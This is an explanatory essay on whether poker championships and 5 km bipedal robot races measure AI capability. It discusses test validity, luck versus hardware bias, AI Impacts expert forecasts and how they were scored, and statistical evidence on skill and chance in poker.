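# When a Challenge Does Not Measure AI: Separating Capability from Luck, Hardware and Physical Limits

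## What it takes for a challenge to measure AI

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often mark its progress by challenges, which are tasks that machines had not managed when the challenge was proposed. Many are contests that humans already hold among themselves. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when a few dozen such tasks will become feasible. Two of the tasks are odd because they depend on so much besides intelligence. One is to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and the other is to beat "the fastest human runners" over 5 kilometres of city streets "using a bipedal robot body". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives both wordings, from surveys in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey used the same wording for the race, according to AI Impacts'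 *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

In these surveys, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. So the forecasts are about what labs could do, and an actual championship or race would only be evidence of that ability. The strength of that evidence depends on what besides good AI can win a poker tournament or a 5 km race.

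### Poker and walking robots

Poker is a betting game with hidden cards. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the variant played in the World Series of Poker's best-known tournament, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players bet before the first shared cards appear and again after each of the three steps. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise, and "no-limit" means that a raise can be as large as all the chips the player has on the table. The pot goes to the best five-card hand, or to the last player left if everyone else folds, so bluffing can work. The private cards are hidden information, meaning facts relevant to a decision that one player knows and another does not. Two players must bet before they see their cards, so there is always something to win. The larger of these forced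 bets, the big blind (bb), is also the unit for measuring winnings, usually per hundred hands (bb/100). In a cash game, the chips are money, the blinds stay the same, and a player can leave or buy more chips between hands. In a tournament, everybody pays the same fee for the same number of chips, the blinds rise on a timetable, and a player who runs out of chips is out, though some events sell a second entry. The tournament ends when one player has won all the chips.

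A walking robot's sensors measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the trunk, while cameras or laser scanners detect the street ahead. The controller, which is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, calculates each joint's next movement many times a second, because a body on two legs starts to fall as soon as the corrections stop. Actuators, which are motors with their gearing, move the joints, and a battery powers the motors and the computer. The AI is in the controller, and the rest is the robot's body. The controller can command a longer and quicker stride, but the leg can only deliver it if the motor has enough torque, the gears withstand the landing and the battery lasts to the finish.

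### Validity

Psychologists have long worried about this kind of problem, since they cannot observe intelligence or mathematical knowledge directly. They use the term validity for the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. A robot's time over 5 km, for example, is excellent evidence of how fast that robot can run the distance, but doubtful evidence that AI has improved.

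A construct is the quality a test is meant to measure. For the two challenges, the construct is capability, meaning what a system can reliably do through its own decisions rather than one result it achieved. Messick described two ways a test can miss its construct. It can be too narrow and leave out important parts, as a race on a smooth road leaves out stairs. It can also be too broad, so that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance and divided it into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers do worse than they should. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when a sight-reading test happens to use a piece the musician has already practiced.

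Whether something is irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick acknowledged that people will disagree about it. In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader notion that includes explaining one's work. Similarly, motors are part of what a company is buying if it wants legged robots to carry parcels across town, so a race is a sensible trial for that purpose, but motors contaminate a race meant to measure how far AI has come.

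The result of a poker tournament or a robot race depends on the quality of the decisions, chance, the body and the rules. In poker, the body hardly matters, since somebody can push the chips for the program, but chance matters a great deal. The rules also matter, because rising blinds shrink every stack relative to the bets. A player down to ten big blinds has few options left besides going all in or folding, so good decisions have less effect on the result. In a robot race, chance matters much less, though a robot can slip or overheat a joint. The body matters much more because it limits the robot's speed, and the rules determine such things as whether a human may steer.

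Ordinary AI tests, which consist of on-screen questions, have a milder form of the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. It recommends measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a specific format, so a model may get the answer right and still lose the point because of the layout. The paper recommends testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a scorer can tell a formatting error from a wrong answer.

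In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) quantified this sort of contamination. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked at how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models. If benchmarks measure what they are meant to, two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than a test of reasoning agrees with a test of something else. For a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), they compared the effect of a shared concept with the effect of a shared answer format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model. Both made rankings more alike, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer tests of refusal. These are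 correlations across benchmarks that different people built for different purposes, so they can't show what would happen if one changed only the format of a given test. Still, if answer format affects rankings this much, a difference in motors very likely affects them too.

### Noise and bias

Chance and motors distort a result in different ways, and it helps to write the result as a sum:

measured average = capability + bias + noise

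Noise is chance variation, and its effect on the average result shrinks as a contest is repeated. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. It falls with the square root of the number of trials, so four times as many trials halve it. Bias is a constant advantage or handicap that repetition does not reduce.

In a hypothetical series of 5 km races, two robots use the same software, but one has stronger motors that save it 90 seconds per race. Chance typically shifts the gap between them by 60 seconds, so a single race might show a gap of 30 seconds or 150, and a careful observer would conclude little from it. After 36 races, the standard error falls to 10 seconds and the average gap is close to 90. An observer who attributes that gap to the software now has a precise estimate of a difference that doesn't exist, and more races would make the estimate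 more precise without correcting the mistake.

Messick's terms match this division fairly well. He called construct-irrelevant variance "reliable", meaning that it recurs each time, and he treated errors from the choice of occasion or scorer separately, under reliability.

Whether a factor counts as noise or bias depends on what varies between trials. If each team keeps its own robot all season, differences between the motors are a bias. Drawing lots for the robots before every race turns a good motor into luck that evens out over the season. Poker does something similar with the blinds, which move around the table so that everyone pays them in turn.

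The result of a poker championship is distorted mostly by noise, and averaging over many tournaments would remove most of it. Some bias would remain, for instance if the field were full of weak opponents. The main problem with a robot race is bias, which a hundred more races between the same machines would not reduce. Noise gets too little attention even where repetition takes almost no effort. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

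### Two ways to misread a result

Success in a challenge can be mistaken for AI progress when something else caused it. A mediocre poker program might win a title because it was dealt good cards for a few days, or a team might break a record by putting better motors on last year's robot without changing the software. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post on how to choose such challenges, warns about any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time", because a fluke or a loosely defined criterion can satisfy it. Its example is a 1984 book by a program named Racter, which would probably not have found a publisher if a human had written it. Anyone who had chosen "first published book by an AI" as a milestone would have had to count it as met some four decades ago. The risk grows with the number of entrants, because each of fifty programs in a tournament has its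 own chance of getting lucky, and the headlines go to the one that does.

The opposite mistake is to blame a failure on a lack of ability when the AI was good enough. The best player in a poker tournament usually doesn't win it, and a program can play a hand perfectly, put in all its chips as the favourite and be knocked out by the last card. A controller that could run a fast 5 km on a better machine will stop at the third kilometre if the battery runs out there. Messick wrote of human candidates that low scores should not occur because something irrelevant keeps them from showing their competence.

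The two mistakes can also occur one after the other and give a false date for when AI became good enough. Suppose the control software becomes good enough for robots to outrun people four years before the motors and batteries do. The robots will lose for those four years and then start winning. Someone who uses the races to measure AI will conclude that it stagnated and then suddenly improved, although the software did not change at that point.

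### Four tests

Since the ingredients differ in kind, no single check separates them. Four can do most of the work.

The simplest method is to repeat the contest. This averages out noise if the trials are independent, but ten races in one heatwave are closer to one trial than to ten because the same heat affects them all. The contestants must also stay the same, and human opponents learn a program's habits and may play differently by the end of a long match.

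Measuring what the software contributes requires changing the controller while keeping the same robot body. If two teams load their programs onto identical robots, any difference in performance that remains after enough runs is due to the programs. Benchmark researchers can rarely make such a clean comparison. A controller tuned for months on one model of robot has an advantage on that model, so both teams need the same time to prepare. The equivalent in a card game is to hold the deal constant by having both programs play the same cards.

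The reverse swap keeps the controller and changes the body. If a robot gets new motors, runs the old software and finishes three minutes sooner, the improvement comes from mechanical engineering. This swap is harder because controllers usually depend on the weight and length of the legs they were made for. Some retuning is unavoidable, and too much of it turns the controller into a different one.

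Finally, one can equalise the interface, meaning what each contestant perceives and how it is allowed to act. A poker program on a network receives every bet as an exact number and has no facial expressions to reveal its hand, while a person at a table counts chips by eye and may notice that an opponent is nervous. These differences in access have little to do with how well either contestant decides. Full equality may be impossible, since a camera and an eye do not see in the same way, but one can at least remove the large differences.

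AI Impacts wrote some of these controls into other items on its list. The task for StarCraft 2, a strategy video game, is to beat the best human players "at least 50% of the time", which requires repeated games, and to do it from "a video of the screen", which makes part of the interface the same for both sides. The task of assembling LEGO sets specifies "non-specialized robotics hardware". The poker item has none of these controls. The race item requires two legs, which rules out wheels, but does not limit the motors.

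Even all four tests together may not yield a neat division of credit, because the parts can interact. Here are invented finishing times for two controllers on two bodies, in minutes over 5 km:

| | Weak motors | Strong motors |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 25 | 22 |
| New controller | 24 | 17 |

Replacing the old controller and weak motors with the new controller and strong motors cuts the time by eight minutes. The new controller alone saves one minute and the strong motors alone save three, so the other four come only from combining them. A team that changed the software first would credit it with one minute, while a team that changed the motors first would credit the software with five. This is because a better controller can't get more out of a weak motor that is already at its limit. Rising blinds in poker have a similar effect, because stacks become shallower relative to the blinds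 and the same gap in skill is worth less. There may therefore be no single answer to how much of a win was due to AI, but there is one to how much a particular controller gained on a particular body.

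## What experts forecast for the poker and running milestones

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to forecast the poker and running milestones. The combined 2016 forecast was a 50% chance that a program could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by about the start of 2020, and a 50% chance that a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners by early 2028.

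Fewer people gave those dates than the size of the surveys suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports 352 respondents, or 21% of the authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent was asked about only a few of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so 37 people answered on poker and 28 on the race. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey had 2,778, because the organisers invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. About 250 people rated each task that year. The wider pool hardly affected these two forecasts. When Grace and colleagues compared researchers from the original conferences with the newcomers, the two groups' even-odds dates differed by about half a year for poker and about a month for the race.

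### Two ways of asking when

All the forecasts concern when a task becomes feasible for a top lab with a year to work on it. AI Impacts asked for this in two ways and assigned respondents to one or the other at random. Half of them received the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they named the number of years until the task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half received the fixed-years framing, in which they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers, and the 2017 paper gives the combined estimates in the last row:

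| 2016 survey | Poker | 5 km race |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 3 | 10 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 5.5 | 20 |
| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 30% |
| Chance within 20 years | 90% | 70% |
| Chance within 50 years | 99% | 95% |
| Combined estimate, years until a 50% chance | 3.6 | 11.8 |

The two halves of the table don't agree. One group's median forecast gave poker a 90% chance within 5.5 years, which implies at least 90% within ten, but the other group's median for ten years was 70%. For the race, one group gave a 50% chance within ten years and the other gave 30%. With perhaps fifteen or twenty people in each group, some of this could be chance. But AI Impacts found that the fixed-years framing led to later dates for most of the tasks, and the effect appeared again in 2023 with a far larger sample. The fixed-years group gave a 50%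 chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave the same chance within 17. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

In both halves of the table, poker comes well before the race. That order is the most reliable finding in the 2016 data. The dates are much less reliable, because rephrasing the question can move them by years.

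### From three numbers to one date

To combine the answers, the analysts first turned each person's three numbers into a curve showing the chance that the task is feasible by any given time. They used the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, in which the probability density at time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. The chance of feasibility starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three answers exactly, so the analysts chose the one with the smallest squared errors.

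A gamma curve with k = 3 and θ = 1.1 years roughly fits the median poker answers, though the analysts fitted curves to each individual's answers, not to the medians. It gives a 6% chance after one year, 51% after three and 88% after five and a half, compared with respondents' 10%, 50% and 90%. At ten years the curve reaches 99%, while the median answer in the fixed-years group was 70%.

The analysts then averaged the curves of all the respondents to a task:

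F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is when this average reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of a robot winning the race within five years at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the published answer is five years, even though two of the three strongly disagree with it. Averaging probabilities instead of dates keeps one extreme answer from changing the result much. Some respondents in 2023 wrote "never", which the analysts entered as 100 million years, and the exact figure made no difference.

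### Poker in 2023

Grace and colleagues repeated all the 2016 tasks in the later surveys, whether or not they thought the tasks had already been achieved. They published the newer dates for individual tasks as points on a chart, so the order is easier to read than the years. In the 2023 survey, poker was the fifth earliest of 39 tasks. The race was 31st, just after matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Experts gave both poker and the race at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They expected only six tasks to take longer than that to reach even odds, including wiring a house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

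In October 2023, AI researchers still placed the poker milestone in the future, four years after a program had beaten professionals at six-player hold'em. Some surely didn't follow poker research, but the survey method also partly explains the result. Asking how many years "until" a task is feasible implies that it isn't feasible yet. A respondent could presumably enter zero, but a gamma curve only covers time after the survey, so the combined date has to fall in the future even if most respondents think the task is done. Respondents may also have known about the 2019 program but considered a championship with a huge field different from a six-player table. The published forecasts aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

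Other forecasts were odd too. A reader who went through the 2022 data complained that researchers had placed several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT managed within months. The same reader said they had done this with at least one other task that somebody had clearly achieved before the survey went out, so forecasts like these are better evidence of what researchers had noticed than of what was coming.

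### "Win" and "well enough to win"

The survey's poker task is to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", which is a standard of play. That wording measures capability better than requiring an actual win, because luck could let a weak program win or make a strong one lose.

The poker milestone does not specify how well a program must play. On the loosest reading, it only needs some chance of winning, which any competent program had long before 2016. On the strictest, it must be better than everyone else in the field. An intermediate reading might require it to match the professionals who regularly contend. The median respondent in 2016 gave even odds of reaching the milestone within three years, so the loosest reading was probably not the most common, but nobody knows how many respondents used each of the others.

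Other items on the list show how AI Impacts could have been more precise. The Putnam task is to perform "as well as the best human entrants", which compares the machine with particular people instead of requiring it to win a prize, and the StarCraft task sets a win rate. A similarly precise poker task would specify the opponents, the number of hands and the winnings required.

The race item is worded as an event, "beat the fastest human runners", but the distinction between an ability and an event matters much less here. A robot that can finish a 5 km race one minute ahead of any human will win nearly every time. The definition of feasibility also makes sense for this item, because a lab can build a faster robot but can't control the luck in a week of poker.

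Summaries of the surveys tend to lose these distinctions. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, reported that after four years bots would "likely be able to win" the World Series. This wording keeps the idea of ability but omits the standard of play, and a reader could easily mistake it for a prediction that a bot would win. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts, shortened the two tasks in his results table to "Win World Series of Poker" and "Beat a human in a 5km race". A robot that beat a slow jogger would meet the shortened description of the race, though he gave the full descriptions of both tasks in an appendix.

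### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

By February 2023, enough time had passed to check the early part of the forecasts. Levermore judged which of the 32 tasks had become feasible within five and a half years of the survey. He allowed one more year for a lab to do the work and counted only public achievements. He judged that ten tasks had been met, including poker but not the race, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

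His measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had dated. Poker had reached 90% at exactly five and a half years and counted as 90%. The race had passed 10% at five years and would not reach 50% until ten, so it counted as 10%. By this rule both were excellent forecasts, each adding a squared error of only 0.01:

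poker: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

race: (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01

The experts scored 0.21 over all 32 tasks, a little better than answering 50% every time. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be one and a half times as fast. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31, so the experts seem to have had some idea of which tasks would come first.

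Whether the poker task was met depends on the words "well enough". No program had won the World Series by 2023, so a scorer who required an actual win would have marked the task as not met. Experts had given poker a 90% chance by that date, the highest for any task, so their squared error would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, among the worst in the set. Averaged over 32 tasks, that change alone would raise their overall score from 0.21 to about 0.235, more than halfway to the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

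Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article that scored the same survey, also counts poker as achieved. It gives 2019 as both the year this happened and the year experts had expected it. This match slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because 2019 comes from the median answer of three years, while the combined estimate of 3.6 years points to about the start of 2020.

Readers of Levermore's post disputed several of his other verdicts, and he then changed two of them, marking StarCraft as not met and the task of explaining a machine's moves in a game as met. These changes worsened the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. On StarCraft, the best-known program could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. One reader replied that its developers had deliberately limited how fast it could act, and that an unrestricted version might well beat anybody. If so, the task was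 feasible but nobody had tried to demonstrate it.

This objection applies to the whole exercise, because the survey asked what a lab could do if it chose to, while the scoring counted only what labs had done and published. Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult, is the clearest example. The experts gave even odds of superhuman play within four years and 90% within six, but Levermore had to mark it as not met. He thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried, and he accepted that counting only what labs had done made the expert forecasts look better than they were. The same doubt applies to the 5 km race. No robot had beaten the fastest runners by 2023, but the lack of an attempt is weak evidence about what a determined lab could have built.

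### AI, robot bodies or a lab's interest

A date for the race combines at least two forecasts, one for the control software and one for the robot's body. The body is especially important because the definition of feasibility sets a one-year limit. A lab can rent the computers that run a poker program, but somebody has to design and test a racing robot's legs, motors and batteries. If the software were ready today but the body needed three years of engineering, the race would not yet be feasible, and its date would depend on the engineering.

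Respondents in 2016 may have taken physical limits into account. Of the three tasks that need a robot body, they expected laundry folding first, in 5.6 years, then LEGO assembly in 8.4 years and the race in 11.8. Folding and assembly are mostly problems of perception and control for arms that already exist, while the race pushes a machine to its physical limits. But respondents could also have put the race last because they thought balancing at high speed was a hard software problem.

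The change between 2022 and 2023 suggests the opposite. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities framing, the average answer for even odds on the race fell by about 3.5 years, after trimming extreme answers. The average for poker fell by about one year, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 3.5 years to a rise of 1.4, so there may have been no change. The most obvious development between the surveys was the release of ChatGPT and its competitors, which do not improve a robot's motors. Respondents may also have seen better robots, or expected language models to speed up engineering in general, but it seems at least as likely that they had become more optimistic about AI and shortened their forecasts for the race along with everything else. Even this evidence is only suggestive, because the interval for the race runs from a fall of 0.3 years to a fall of 6.8, and the race is one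 of more than thirty comparisons.

The respondents' expertise is also a problem for the running forecasts, because they had published in machine learning and some may never have worked with motors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defends the sample by citing a separate survey in which roboticists and AI experts gave similar dates, 2065 and 2061, for machines that can do most human work. Its own respondents gave 2057. Agreement on such a broad question doesn't show that the groups would agree about how long a robot's battery lasts at racing speed.

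Asking separate questions could settle much of this. For the race, one could ask when software will be able to control a given robot close to the limits of its motors, when a two-legged body will be able to hold a record pace for 5 km, and whether any lab will want to pay for the attempt. The published forecasts combine the first two questions into one date and rely on respondents to ignore the third.

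## How much one poker championship can show

A cash game, where every hand counts equally, is a useful starting point for working out how strongly a World Series win would suggest that a program plays well enough.

### How many hands reveal an edge

Suppose a player's winnings in a single hand have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly how far one result typically lies from the average. The square of σ is the variance. If the hands are independent, their variances add up, so the total over n hands has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing the total by n gives the average per hand, and dividing its standard deviation by n gives the standard error:

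standard error = σ√n / n = σ / √n

A strong professional might win 5 bb/100, or 0.05 bb per hand. Take 10 bb per hand as an illustrative standard deviation. Researchers often want a result at least two standard errors above zero, because a player who only breaks even gets that far by luck about 2% of the time. The professional's edge equals two standard errors when

0.05 = 2 × 10 / √n

√n = 400

n = 160,000 hands

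Even after 160,000 hands, this professional would pass the test only half the time, because luck pushes the measured average below the true one as often as above it.

*Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) gives a better value for the standard deviation, using records of 76.9 million hands of online no-limit hold'em cash games from October 2009 to September 2010. The study ranked players by their results in the first six months, then compared the winnings of the best 1% and the worst 1% on hands drawn at random from the second six months. The best players averaged 21.2 bb/100 more than the worst, and after 1,471 hands they were ahead in 75% of the draws. The paper treats 75% as the point where skill starts to outweigh chance. If skill decided half of all contests and a coin flip decided the rest, the better player would win all of the first group and half of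 the second, or 75% overall.

Those figures imply a standard deviation. On a normal curve, being ahead 75% of the time means that the expected gap is 0.674 standard errors. The gap contains the luck of two players, so its standard error is σ√(2/n):

0.212 = 0.674 × σ × √(2 / 1,471)

σ ≈ 8.5 bb per hand

This assumes that both groups' results vary equally. It also fits the rest of the simulation well, where the better players were behind 43% of the time after 100 hands and 4% after 10,000. With 8.5 instead of 10, the professional needs about 116,000 hands.

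That is far more than 1,471, for two reasons. The simulation compared extremes, and the gap between them was about four times as large as the professional's edge, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of 18. Its 75% standard is also much easier to meet than two standard errors.

### How many hands a championship contains

The Main Event, the best-known World Series of Poker tournament, took the finalists eleven days in 2026. An old post in a University of Alberta archive assumes 29 hands an hour at a nine-player table. At that rate, a player who lasts to the end would play about 3,200 hands over eleven ten-hour days. That estimate may be too high. Corriere dello Sport's *Lucas Jumalon è il nuovo campione del mondo* (2026) numbers the decisive hand 167 and reports that play ended a few hands later. If that count began at the final table, which took up the last three days, the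 total was closer to 2,500.

Over 3,200 hands the standard error is 15 bb/100, three times the professional's edge. In a cash game of that length, the professional would lose money 37% of the time. A player would have to play 36 championships to the last hand to reach 116,000 hands. Most entrants are eliminated long before the last hand. PokerNews' *WSOP Main Event Payouts Announced* (2026) lists 3,690 of the 9,208 players as still in on Day 2, when nobody could have played more than about 600 hands at that pace.

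Some players distrust such calculations. Card Player's *Variance* argues that a win rate depends on the opponents: it is large with three weak players at the table, small with one, and negative with none after the house takes its fee. This is a fair criticism of the 5 bb/100 figure, and the Main Event does attract many amateurs. But a professional who won at twice that rate would still need about 29,000 hands, or nine full championships.

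Tournament hands also carry very unequal weight. Every player in 2026 started with 60,000 chips. The big blind was 2,000 on Day 2 and, judging by the stacks in Pokerati's *2026 WSOP Final Week Recap* (2026), about 1.5 million at the final table, ten times the average Day 2 stack of 150,000. Because a few late pots matter far more than hundreds of early ones, 3,200 tournament hands provide less evidence about a player than 3,200 cash-game hands.

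### The chance of winning

A championship win is a different kind of evidence from an average over hands, because it is so rare. In a field of 10,000 equal players, each has a 0.01% chance. A player five times as likely to win as the average has a 0.05% chance, and entering every year for 50 years raises it only to

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^50 ≈ 2.5%

The real numbers are close to this. Pokerati's *2026 WSOP Main 4th Largest in History* (2026) gives fields of 10,043 entrants in 2023, 10,112 in 2024, 9,735 in 2025 and 9,208 in 2026. With 9,208 entrants every year, the same player would have a 0.054% chance of winning each year and a 2.7% chance of winning at least once in 50 years. The player would have to enter for nearly 1,300 years to have an even chance of at least one title.

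A player with only a small advantage can be five times as likely as an average player to win the championship. The champion has to turn one starting stack into 9,208 of them, which means doubling it a little over 13 times. In a simplified tournament of only double-or-nothing contests, an average player wins each one with a probability of 50%. A player who wins each with a probability of 56.5% is five times as likely to win all of them. Real tournaments are more complicated, but a small advantage still builds up over the course of one, and even a player who has it is very unlikely to win the title.

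### What a win says about the winner

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose every player is either strong or ordinary, and a strong player is five times as likely to win the title as an ordinary one. (If strong players are rare, an ordinary player's chance is almost the same as the average.) Then

odds of being strong after a win = odds before × 5

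The conclusion therefore depends on the prior, which is how likely the player was to be strong before the tournament. The last column uses the 2026 field:

| Chance of being strong, before | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.9996% |
| 10% | 36% | 9.996% |
| 50% | 83% | 49.99% |
| 90% | 98% | 89.996% |

The last two Main Event champions had very different records before they won. Michael Mizrachi, who won in 2025, already had seven World Series titles in other events, so there was strong evidence that he was good. Lucas Jumalon, who won in 2026 at the age of 22, had previously earned $180,000 in live tournaments, according to Pokerati. He may well be excellent, since such a short record is little evidence either way, but his title alone is much weaker evidence of skill than Mizrachi's title and earlier record combined. Infobae's *La fortuna que se llevó un jugador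 de póker de 22 años* (2026) reports that Jumalon had one of the shortest stacks on his first day and was close to elimination. La Opinión's *Tiene 22 años y se lleva $10 millones de dólares* (2026) credits him with concentration, a cool head and an eye for his opponents' moves, but an ordinary player on a lucky run would probably have been described the same way.

La Opinión also describes the last hand, in which Jumalon was all in with a king and a six against an ace and a seven, and won with three sixes. That hand decided little, because his opponent was already down to a few big blinds. The luck that mattered was spread over many earlier hands. After winning the 2023 championship, Daniel Weinman said that "you need so much luck to win any poker tournament", as quoted in Card Player's *Daniel Weinman Wins Largest WSOP Main Event Ever For $12.1 Million* (2023).

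### Skill in one summer of tournaments

The factor of five is an assumption, but it can be compared with data from *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011). The two economists had complete entry lists for all 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series, covering 32,496 players and 72,951 entries. Before looking at the results, they marked 720 players as highly skilled because these players appeared in published rankings, had been among the top 250 money winners in the 2009 series, or had won a World Series event before. Choosing the group in advance matters because a group chosen from the results could include players who were just lucky.

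The 720 skilled players made a return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. The average player loses 7.5% because the organisers keep that share. The skilled group reached final tables 19% more often than average, and the rest 6% less often. When a skilled player was paired with another player from the same tournament, the skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. This includes only pairs in which at least one player won money, because the lists don't rank anyone else.

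The skilled group's 30.5% return depends heavily on one tournament, the Main Event. Without it, the return falls to 9.8%, against a loss of 13.8% for the other players. Subtracting the totals without the Main Event from the full totals shows that the skilled group paid about $5.7 million to enter it and won $13.6 million. One tournament out of 57 produced $7.9 million of the group's $10.9 million profit. The Main Event's first prize alone was nearly $9 million, more than the group's profit from that tournament, so a few hands late in the event could have changed the overall return drastically.

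Players ranked as skilled made up 565 of the 7,315 Main Event entries, or 7.7%. If each was five times as likely to win as any other player, the prior probability that one of them would become champion was about 30%. If each was only 1.27 times as likely to win, matching their advantage in reaching final tables, the probability was just under 10%. In both cases, the champion of such a field is probably someone the rankings don't list. The rankings are an imperfect guide to skill and surely missed some strong players, so the true advantage of strong players is likely to be larger than 1.27.

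The 311 players who had won a World Series event in an earlier year lost 14.3% of their entry fees in 2010, almost as much as the players on none of the lists. With the Main Event excluded, they did slightly worse than those players. Each of the other five criteria for skill identified a group that made a profit. Some past winners may have earned their titles decades before against weaker fields, and one summer's prize money is very noisy. Still, titles were the worst of the six predictors, which is a reason to doubt that a title proves skill.

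### Skill over many hands

The online records show much more clearly what happens as the number of hands grows. Potter van Loon and colleagues divided the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months into ten equal groups by win rate. Across all its members' hands, the top group won 32.7 bb/100 in those six months and the bottom group lost 36.1. Among those who kept playing, the top group won 5.1 bb/100 in the next six months and the bottom group lost 5.9. Most of the initial difference therefore came from luck, but the remaining gap of 11 bb/100 would not exist if results were pure luck.

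An individual player's win rate in the first half still explained only 2.2% of the variance in win rates in the second half. When the players were pooled into 100 groups by rank and each group was treated as a single player, the first-half win rate explained 66.7% of the variance. Each group had, on average, about 2.1 million hands in the first half and a million in the second. The players and their skill were the same in both calculations, but pooling cancelled out most of the luck.

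One possible flaw is that losing players run out of money and stop before their bad results can even out. But earlier results still predicted later ones when the comparison used the same number of hands for every player. The data come from cash games, so it is only a conjecture that tournaments reward skill to a similar degree.

### Comparing poker with chess

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, compared poker with other games by means of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. A player's expected score against an opponent depends on the difference between their ratings:

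expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

After each match, a player's rating changes by

k × (actual score − expected score)

where the constant k sets how fast ratings react to new results. For each game the authors chose the k that best predicted the results. In a game of pure chance, past results predict nothing, so everyone's rating stays near the starting value. The more a game rewards skill, the further the ratings spread out, provided that the players differ in skill.

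Their two-player poker data covered 191,704 small online tournaments with an entry fee of $3.50. Among players with at least 25 matches, the standard deviation of the ratings was 22.9 points, compared with 171.7 in chess and 218.8 in tennis. A player one standard deviation better than the opponent therefore wins 53.3% of matches in poker and 72.9% in chess. As a benchmark, they replaced half of the chess results with coin flips, which reduced the standard deviation to 44.9. They had to replace about three quarters of the results to bring it down to poker's level.

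These tournaments resemble the double-or-nothing contests described earlier, because the two players start with equal stacks and the winner takes both. A player with a 53.3% chance of winning each doubling is 2.3 times as likely as the average player to win a championship with 9,208 entrants. A player who is five times as likely to win is about two standard deviations above average, so the assumed factor of five describes a very good player, at least among people who enter $3.50 tournaments.

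A player who wins 53.3% of matches on average needs to play 105 to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. In nine-player tournaments, the figure is 165. *Skat and Poker*, Heidelberg University's press summary of the study, wrongly describes the better player as "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games. A player with a 75% chance of being ahead is about three times as likely to be ahead as the opponent.

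Duersch and colleagues conclude that poker depends mostly on chance, while Levitt and Miles find a substantial role for skill. Both were addressing courts that treat games of chance as gambling. Their win rates, 53.3% and 54.9%, are similar, although they measure somewhat different things. They disagree mostly about what to compare those rates with. Levitt and Miles chose American baseball, which isn't considered a game of chance even though teams from the previous year's playoffs win 55.7% of their games against the others. Duersch and colleagues chose chess. Their measure also depends on who plays, because a group of equally good players would have a narrow spread of ratings even in a game of pure skill.

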